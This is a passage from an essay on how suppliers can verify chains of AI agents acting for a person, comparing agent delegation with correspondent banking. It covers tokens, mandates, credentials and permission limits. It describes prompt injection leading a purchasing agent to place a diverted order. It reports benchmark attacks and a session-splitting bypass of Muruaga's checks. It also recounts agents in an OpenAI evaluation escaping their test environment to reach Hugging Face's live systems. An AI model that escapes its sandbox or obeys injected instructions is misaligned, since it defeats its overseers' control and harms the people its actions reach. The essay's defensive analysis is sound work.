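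Banks routinely make that kind of refusal. FinCEN's proposed ban on ABLV would have required a New York bank to stop a payment because it named ABLV, even if a respectable respondent had sent it.

The restriction makes sense because the evidence about earlier actors is weak. The server signs the whole token, but RFC 8693 does not require the assistant to sign its own step, or the server to check that the two tokens it combines belong to the same task. Someone with tokens from two unrelated tasks might therefore obtain a token recording a handover that never happened. A supplier that refused orders based on such records could punish an innocent assistant.

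Tokens are also harder to use between organisations. South finds that OAuth works well when one organisation controls both the agents and the services they use, but may fall short when different organisations control them. The university's server can confirm who the chemist is, but the supplier has to decide whether to trust that server.

Each agent may also have to be registered in advance with each business partner, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. If 50 purchasing agents each dealt with 200 suppliers, that would mean 10,000 registrations. A draft IETF standard would avoid this by letting an agent identify itself with a web address where its public keys are available. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, already recommends this method for agents that have not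 registered.

### Who asked, what they authorised, and whether this order follows

Suppose the supplier's agent receives a delegation token that contains the whole chain. The token lets the purchasing agent order any chemical that the lab's licence covers, up to $500 an order. But the order is for five litres instead of two, at $450, and the delivery address is a self-storage unit.

| Question | What the supplier's agent can establish |
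|---|---|
| Who asked? | The chemist, through the assistant and the purchasing agent |
| What did the chemist authorise? | Orders for chemicals on the licence, up to $500 each |
| Does this order follow from what the chemist asked for? | The token does not show this |

The answer to the last question is no, yet nobody has forged anything. The server issued the token, and the order is within the token's limits. The purchasing agent could also sign the order, but the signature would prove only that the agent sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. The agent may have misread the request, or it may have come across a web page with hidden instructions while comparing prices, an attack known as prompt injection.

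*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by executives of a company that sells a system for this problem, describes two other possibilities. An agent can produce a valid signature after its principal has lost the authority to make the purchase, or for purchase details that differ from those a person approved.

AGNTCY describes another case, from a security evaluation at OpenAI. Agents assigned to solve a benchmark exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that might help. A perfect record of who assigned the task would not have revealed the problem, because the people running the test really had asked the agents to solve the benchmark.

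A2A makes the last question harder to answer because neither the message nor the task has a field for the objective, or even for the skill the sender wants to use. The supplier's agent has to infer both from the text. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender would declare the operation it wanted. The declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, since otherwise a dishonest agent could declare more authority. Nobody has registered such an extension, and it would not have helped with the chemist's order, because the purchasing agent would have written the declaration and would presumably have declared five litres.

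### Limits that software can check

Software can answer part of the question if the principal states the purpose at the start, in a form that software can compare with each action. Muruaga built such a system, described in *Bounded Agents* (2026). A signed record states the objective and the permitted actions and resources. Software outside the AI model checks every action against the record, so an agent misled by hidden instructions cannot switch the checks off.

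Each agent in the chain gets only the permissions that the previous agent had and that its own role allows. Suppose the lab's licence covers solvents A, B and C, the assistant may order A and B, and the purchasing agent may order B and D. The purchasing agent can then order only what is on all three lists:

{A, B, C} ∩ {A, B} ∩ {B, D} = {B}

Bans, by contrast, accumulate from one agent to the next. If the chemist forbids any single agent from both reading confidential files and sending email outside the university, no later agent can lift the ban. Without the ban, an agent with both permissions could leak a file without exceeding either permission.

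Muruaga tested the limits by assuming that an attack had already worked on the model. The test software inserted the attacker's action right after the agent's first legitimate one. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system cut the success rate of attempts to leak data from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work, to zero. Checking actions against the stated purpose reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' score for legitimate work also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

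The results for data leaks are strong, but the system would probably let the storage-unit order through. It checks the type of action and the resource, and leaves the details of each request to other software. An order for solvent B would pass whether it was for two litres or five. The supplier would also have to trust whoever ran the checks, and in this chain that might be the purchasing company.

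### Asking the chemist

A2A lets the supplier's agent find out more directly, by asking back up the chain. The agent can pause the task, mark it as needing authorisation and explain why. The purchasing agent can then pause its own task and pass the request to the assistant, which can ask the chemist. Banks send similar requests for information, but usually after the money has moved, whereas the supplier's agent can wait for the answer before it ships anything.

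The chemist would know at once that five litres for a storage unit was wrong. AGNTCY argues that the person at the top of the chain is well placed to decide, because that person knows the original objective and can compare it with the last agent's proposed action.

But the question passes through the same agents that may have caused the problem. A compromised purchasing agent could approve the order itself, or describe it to the assistant as two litres for the lab. A2A therefore recommends sending the proof of approval directly to the agent that asked for it, over a separate secure channel. This works only if the supplier's agent can recognise a genuine approval from the chemist, which again requires trusting the university's server or some other source of identity.

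A2A also does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. A working draft of the next version specifies only that agents must not assume an approval extends to later messages in the same task, so companies have to settle the rest themselves.

Frequent questions would soon make the approvals worthless. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests and to start approving them by reflex. Suppose a university's agents place 5,000 orders a day and the staff receive two requests for each, which take 30 seconds to read:

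5,000 × 2 × 30 seconds ≈ 83 hours a day

If agents asked only about restricted chemicals, and these made up 1% of orders, the total would fall to 50 minutes. The supplier's agent can easily apply this rule because it knows which of its products are restricted.

### Signed mandates and licences

Another approach is to get the chemist's written approval before the assistant sends the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what a person has agreed to buy. In the original version, the person signs a cart mandate after seeing the exact items and price it contains. An intent mandate covers purchases an agent will make later without the person present, and contains conditions such as a price limit. According to the Linux Foundation, a shopping protocol called UCP can use AP2 mandates to capture "strong cryptographic evidence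 of the user's consent to purchase".

If the chemist had signed a cart mandate for two litres at $180, the supplier's agent could compare the order with the mandate and reject the other three litres. The purchasing agent could not change the mandate without invalidating the signature.

An intent mandate for "lab solvents, up to $500 an order" would cover all five litres, so the supplier's agent would again have to guess what the chemist wanted. People's signatures provide less information about any particular purchase when they give their agents more freedom. This is a serious limitation, because people use agents largely to avoid approving each purchase themselves.

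A mandate also shows only that someone agreed to buy the solvent, not that they may lawfully have it. A thief with a working payment card could sign a valid mandate. For restricted goods, the supplier needs evidence from the licensing authority.

DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) points out that agents have no standard way to prove their qualifications or show on whose authority they act. The software company proposes verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The supplier's agent could pause the task and ask for the lab's licence as a verifiable credential. A copy would not be enough, because the purchasing agent could keep it and attach it to someone else's order. Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a valid permission at one step does not establish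 permission at the next.

But if the licence includes the lab's address, the supplier can ship only to that address. The order to ship to the storage unit would then fail even if the supplier's agent knew nothing about the chemist or the assistant. I would want this check before the others described here because it does not depend on any agent in the chain telling the truth. It would not catch an order for too much solvent or a dishonest person at the lab. It also works only for tasks with a destination that someone can verify.

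### What is in use and what is still a draft

When Google donated A2A, it named agent identity and delegated authority among the topics that still needed open standards. Several people have since submitted drafts to the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, so a submission is not evidence that the IETF agrees with it. Drafts expire after about six months unless their authors renew them.

The proposal by Prasad and colleagues is the closest to the chemist's problem. It would add common rules for preserving and checking a delegation path through several token exchanges. Its six variants differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. The purchasing company might well prefer to disclose little, because a supplier that learned who the company's customers were could sell to them directly. That concern is legitimate, but a variant that disclosed only the current actor would give the supplier's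 agent little more information about the chain than it has now.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across several kinds of token. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) would add limited grants of authority and a way to report their withdrawal. A draft that the IETF (2026) posted in July would rely mainly on existing standards. It would use the user's identity in access decisions and include it in audit records, which is compatible with RFC 8693 because the user is the subject of a delegation token, not one of its earlier actors. NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

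| Tool | What it could add to the chemist's order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | A check on the purchasing agent's credential, and a way to pause and ask | Released in March 2026 |
| Token exchange with earlier actors | The assistant's name, for the record | Published standard, but A2A does not require it |
| AGNTCY's access rules | A list of tools that an agent may use, with a person's approval for some of them | Available now |
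| AP2 mandates | The chemist's signed consent | Published, but A2A does not require them |
| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | A delegation path that the supplier's agent can check | Draft, June 2026 |
| Common actor records (McGuinness) | The same description of the chain in different kinds of token | Draft, April 2026; that version expired on 1 November |
| Authorisation protocol (Fane) | Limits on what each agent may pass on | Draft, July 2026 |
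| A token tied to a single A2A task | An approval that covers only this order | AGNTCY has published an example but does not issue such tokens |

The last of these would come closest to connecting the order with the chemist's request. AGNTCY's example lists the person, both agents, the task number, the permitted action and the item it applies to, so the supplier's agent could reject anything else. But the objective would still be written in ordinary prose, and AGNTCY accepts that no server can check a request against it. Someone would have to translate "two litres for the lab" into exact limits before the token was issued, and if the assistant did this badly, every later check would enforce the wrong limits.

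## Proposals to apply the banks' methods to chains of agents

Even a token that listed every agent behind the chemist's order would not show the supplier whether any of them deserved trust. Some recent proposals would have companies check agents as banks check customers. Others would make agents vouch for each other, limit what they can pass on, or tie each one to an owner whom investigators could find. Several authors compare an agent with a bank's own customer, but none compares a hired agent with a nested bank, so that comparison must be judged on its own merits.

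### Know your agent

Gorelov proposes in a December 2025 opinion piece, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, that banks apply the three parts of their customer checks to AI agents. The bank would identify the agent and its owner, assess the risks in how the agent behaves and handles data, and monitor it for as long as it has access. Gorelov has in mind an assistant that deals with its owner's bank, for example by moving everything above $2,000 into savings each day.

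Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides "know your agent" into five checks. Here they are for the purchasing agent that wanted five litres of solvent sent to a storage unit:

| Check | What the supplier would ask about the purchasing agent | Would the answer stop the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which company runs it, and who is legally responsible? | No |
| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | No |
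| Authority | What may it order, and up to what sum? | Only if the limits cover quantity or address |
| Provenance | Which instruction led to this order? | Yes, if the record goes back to the chemist and is true |
| Recourse | Who can stop the order or put it right? | No, but it would help afterwards |

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring any agent that takes economically significant actions to have a valid registration, which investigators could trace to a person. A business dealing with the agent would have to verify the registration, much as a bank verifies a customer, and might share liability if it didn't. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a credential that also records what the agent's owner has authorised, so the seller's software can refuse an order outside those limits or refer it to the owner.

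Official support for the idea is less clear. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reported that a note from the International Monetary Fund calls on regulators to require such checks. But in the note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) write that they do not seek to prescribe policy, and list agent identity frameworks among several emerging approaches.

All these checks assume that the register is accurate and that the agent hasn't changed since someone checked it. Gong cites research on an early public register in which many entries were placeholders with no working agent behind them. An operator can also change an agent's model or tools while keeping its name, so Gong wants the monitoring to continue after registration.

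*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that checking one agent does nothing to constrain the next one it hires. Nor does the check necessarily reveal who hired the agent. The supplier could have a perfect file on the purchasing agent and know nothing about the assistant or the chemist, just as a New York bank could have a perfect file on the regional bank and know nothing about that bank's customers. The obvious reply is to make each agent answer for its neighbour in the chain.

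### Agents that vouch for each other

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, would do this for the agents that an agent hires. In the chemist's order it would work like this:

1. An outside body certifies that the purchasing agent is competent to monitor other agents.
2. The purchasing agent hires the supplier's agent, checks its work and signs a report on it. The report might include a quality score and the resources used.
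3. The assistant receives this report, together with signed proof from the supplier's agent. It checks both, along with the purchasing agent's own work, but does not monitor the supplier directly.

Responsibility follows the contracts, so if the supplier ships the wrong chemical, the chemist's side claims against the purchasing company, which claims against the supplier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether a hired agent should have to disclose information only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human at the start of the chain. Under the DeepMind proposal, the information would normally pass up the chain one step at a time.

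These reports go toward the chemist, so they help the assistant find out whether the supplier did its job, but the supplier learns nothing from them about who wanted the solvent. To address the correspondent bank's problem, agents would also have to vouch for whoever gave them the task, the assistant for the chemist and the purchasing agent for the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues do want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, which would help the supplier if it had access.

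In either direction, the method assumes that each agent reports honestly and competently, and small failures add up. If each report is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of four reports is entirely right only 81% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Dishonesty may be a bigger problem than error, because a purchasing company has a reason to vouch for any customer who pays well. Danske's Estonian branch had a similar reason to give false answers to U.S. Bank 3. The value of an outside certificate, like that of an audit of a bank's answers to the Wolfsberg questionnaire, would depend on how thoroughly the certifier checked and who chose the certifier.

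Tomašev and colleagues would also put money at stake. A hired agent would pay a deposit before starting work and could lose it if the other side successfully challenged the result. For the supplier's purposes, the purchasing company would have to pay the deposit. Say that a thief offers the company $2,000 to divert the solvent, and that the supplier discovers one diversion in five. To remove the temptation, the deposit would have to exceed $10,000 on an order worth $450:

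$2,000 ÷ 0.2 = $10,000

An honest company would get its money back, but few could tie up that much for every order. A company that expects to trade for years could deposit less, since it would also lose future business if the supplier caught it cheating.

For long chains, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that later agents do or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. This is better than a chain in which every company can blame the next one. But accepting responsibility helps only to the extent that the company behind the agent can pay for the damage, and a shell company could accept it without having the money.

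### Permissions that narrow at each step

Limits on permissions can work even when an agent lies, as long as the agent doesn't control the software that enforces them. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent pass on only the permissions that a sub-task needs. Muruaga's system also narrows permissions at each step and keeps a running budget. If the chemist allows two irreversible actions and the assistant has already taken one, the purchasing agent has one left.

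Muruaga proves that under these rules a hijacked agent can never reach more than the agent before it in the chain could. But the limit can stay the same from one step to the next, so a long chain is no safer than a short one unless someone narrows the permissions.

Besides the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga ran several others:

| What Muruaga tested | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of agents | 99 scripted cases with two to eight steps, of which the system should allow 23 and refuse 76 | It decided all 99 correctly |
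| Data theft | 544 attacks from InjecAgent, a public benchmark | None succeeded |
| Data theft with a gap in the rules | The same attacks, after Muruaga removed one forbidden pair of actions | 39.9% succeeded |
| Direct harm | 510 InjecAgent attacks | 60.4% succeeded |
| An attacker who knows the system | 24 attack variants that Muruaga designed | The system blocked 23 |

The third result shows how much depends on the rule writer, who has to anticipate every dangerous combination of actions.

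The surviving direct attacks needed only one action, and the agent had permission for it. The storage-unit order is of this type.

The one variant from the last group that got through divided its actions between two sessions. The system starts a new record of past actions with each session, so no single record contained the forbidden combination. BNP Paribas's satellite banks exploited a similar gap when they split a payment in half and let New York see only the second half.

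All the benchmarks were synthetic, and an attacker with months to prepare may do better than the author did. The limits also reduced the number of legitimate jobs that agents completed. In simulated banking tasks, agents completed 68.8% of jobs without the limits, 58.8% when a simulated person could approve risky steps, and 50.0% when the system refused those steps outright. In travel tasks, the version with approvals barely changed the completion rate.

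Muruaga's tests also assume that one trusted system controls the whole chain. Otsuka and colleagues explain that this is hard to achieve between companies because they have no shared vocabulary for permissions. The university may allow "research solvents", the purchasing company "laboratory consumables up to $500", and the supplier "class B products". Software can't determine which of these is the narrowest.

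A good start would be to agree on terms for a few dangerous goods and leave the rest until later. Banks did something similar with their separate message for cover payments.

However, if a thief has taken over the chemist's account, each later agent receives a correctly narrowed share of the thief's permissions. The supplier therefore still needs some way to find out who is at the top of the chain.

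### Owners who stay hidden until something goes wrong

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose using cryptography to tie each agent, for a limited time, to a human who answers for it. Their scheme also records a fingerprint of the agent's model and measures its behavior, so that others could tell if the owner secretly swapped the model. They assume that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost. A valid identifier therefore proves very little unless it can be traced to a person whom a court can reach.

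*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that links an agent to its verified owner without showing the owner's name to other businesses. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the owner is, but not which agents the owner has. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to, but not the person behind it. A supplier sees only that the agent has a verified owner.

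If the solvent turned up in a drug laboratory, investigators would identify the agent from the signature on the order, then compel both agencies to reveal its owner. In the chemist's case, the purchasing agent would have signed the order, so investigators could trace it only as far as the purchasing company.

He and his colleagues argue that the other approaches cannot replace this one. A company can watch everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue, and no set of limits will prevent every harm. This is a strong argument for having a traceable owner but a weaker one for relying on that owner, because the tracing starts after the solvent has gone. The owner may also be a front who was paid to register the agent. The authors acknowledge this problem, which banks know from shell companies.

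The greatest danger is a government that can compel both agencies, because no mathematical barrier stops it from unmasking anyone it likes. He and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that compelling two agencies leaves a visible record. A record in that government's own files seems poor protection for someone it wants to find. The system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, and their July paper contains no measurements.

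Agents can keep names more private than banks can. A New York bank needs the boatyard's name to check it against sanctions lists, but the supplier needs to know only that the buyer has a licence for this solvent that covers the delivery address. A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could establish that the buyer holds a valid licence without naming the chemist. The registration proposed in *How to Count AIs* would also keep the owner's name from the other party in ordinary transactions.

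But Otsuka and colleagues warn that a log of these checks, showing which agent proved what, when and to whom, could reveal how a whole organisation works, even if no proof contains a name. They cite an analysis that found 144 machine identities for every human one in companies' systems, so the log would be long. A competitor who saw a laboratory's log might guess what the laboratory was developing from the licences it used each week.

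The credentials in *Law at the Speed of AI* would reduce this problem, because a seller could check them without contacting anyone else. But a seller who doesn't contact the issuer may not learn that the issuer recently cancelled the licence.

### Watching for patterns when the origin is unknown

A supplier that cannot find out where an order came from can still compare it with other orders. Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents screen the tasks they receive, and cancelling permissions along a whole chain if software detects suspicious behaviour. They explain that this is difficult because someone can divide a harmful aim into tasks that look harmless, and the aim may become visible only when the results are combined.

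Suppose 20 agents each order two litres of solvent. No single order is odd, but 12 of the delivery addresses are units in the same storage building. The supplier would discover this by totalling its orders by building, much as HSBC's US bank might have noticed the drug money by totalling payments by recipient. Totalling the orders by agent would not reveal the pattern, because each agent ordered only once.

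An agent's name is easy to change, so the supplier should count by things that are hard to get many of, such as addresses, licences and payment cards. Among the threats Tomašev and colleagues list is that one person can create a crowd of agents that seem unrelated.

The buyer can respond by placing each order with a different supplier, so that no supplier has several orders to add together. Suppliers could pool their records, but that would reveal their customers to competitors. Pooling only the orders for restricted chemicals would be a reasonable compromise.

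False alarms would also be a problem. Gorelov notes that constant automatic transfers can cause errors in monitoring systems that banks built around human habits. An agent that reorders small amounts of solvent at three in the morning whenever the price dips may be doing exactly what an honest laboratory wants. Suppliers will need time to learn what is normal for agents.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

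Unlike banks, most agents have no licence or supervisor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions. It also asks whether the customer, when an agent controls an account, is the company that deployed the agent, the model's provider or the developer of the agent's software. One answer it describes is to hold a platform's operator responsible for every agent on the platform.

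Gong similarly notes that in ordinary finance an agent cannot trade until an institution has opened an account, checked the customer and decided who is liable. On public blockchains an agent can skip these steps, which leaves its trading partners exposed. The chemist's supplier may be nearly as exposed if it accepts orders from any agent with a working payment card.

ABLV and FBME both had licences and still served criminals for years, so the lack of a licence matters less than it might seem. The threat they feared was losing access to dollars. An agent's owner may also have something to lose, such as the right to buy restricted chemicals, but threatening to take it away works only if suppliers recognise the owner when it returns under another name.

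A bigger difference is that tasks change as agents pass them along. Apart from fees, the boatyard's $40,000 is still $40,000 when it reaches Ohio, and an investigator with both sets of records could match BNP Paribas's Monday transfer with its Wednesday payment to the dollar. The chemist's request might begin as "I need to repeat last month's extraction", become "buy two litres of solvent", and reach the supplier as a product number. Each agent has good reasons for rewriting the task, but an investigator may find no words in common between the first and last versions.

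One remedy would be to attach the chemist's own words to every later message, as the travel rule requires for names. But the supplier and every company in between would then see what the chemist was working on. That is too much disclosure for most purchases, and a signed mandate for the exact items would reveal much less.

Completed tasks can also be harder to reverse than payments. A bank can freeze money that is still in an account, but nobody can unsend an email or recall a chemical that someone has already used. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require stricter checks for irreversible tasks. But sometimes the payment is the harder one to stop, since money can leave an account within hours, while the supplier could hold the solvent for a day with little effect on most laboratories.

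The last difference is that agents are easier to multiply than banks. A new bank needs capital, premises and a regulator's approval, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run hundreds of copies of an agent under a single credential, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. Blocking one agent is therefore much less useful than closing one respondent's account. The nearest banking equivalent is the shell company, which is also easy to create and which banks have handled badly. Limits should apply to the owner, so that a laboratory with a thousand agents can buy no more solvent than a laboratory with one.

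### The cost for small developers

Any of these checks could shut out honest people who can't afford them. If certification costs $20,000 a year, a large company whose agents place a million orders pays two cents an order. A student whose agent places 1,000 orders pays $20 an order, and will probably give up or avoid the check.

Otsuka and colleagues expect many people to avoid a system that blocks every agent without approved credentials. They argue that such a system sorts agents by their owners' money and staff rather than by the agents' trustworthiness, and that people with legitimate work then move to unofficial channels that keep no logs. Correspondent banks created a similar problem when they closed the accounts of small respondents that cost more to vet than their accounts earned.

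Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. They want a minimum level of reliability for every user, and compulsory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions, so that companies can't compete by leaving out the checks. These aims conflict if the checks are expensive and nobody helps small users pay. Otsuka and colleagues suggest demanding strong credentials only where the risk is high. For example, a supplier could sell paper towels to any agent that pays and ask for a licence only when the order includes a restricted solvent.

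A small developer who needs certification could send orders through a larger company's certified agent. That would be cheap and probably popular, but it would be nesting again, because the supplier would depend on the larger company to check the developers who use its agent.
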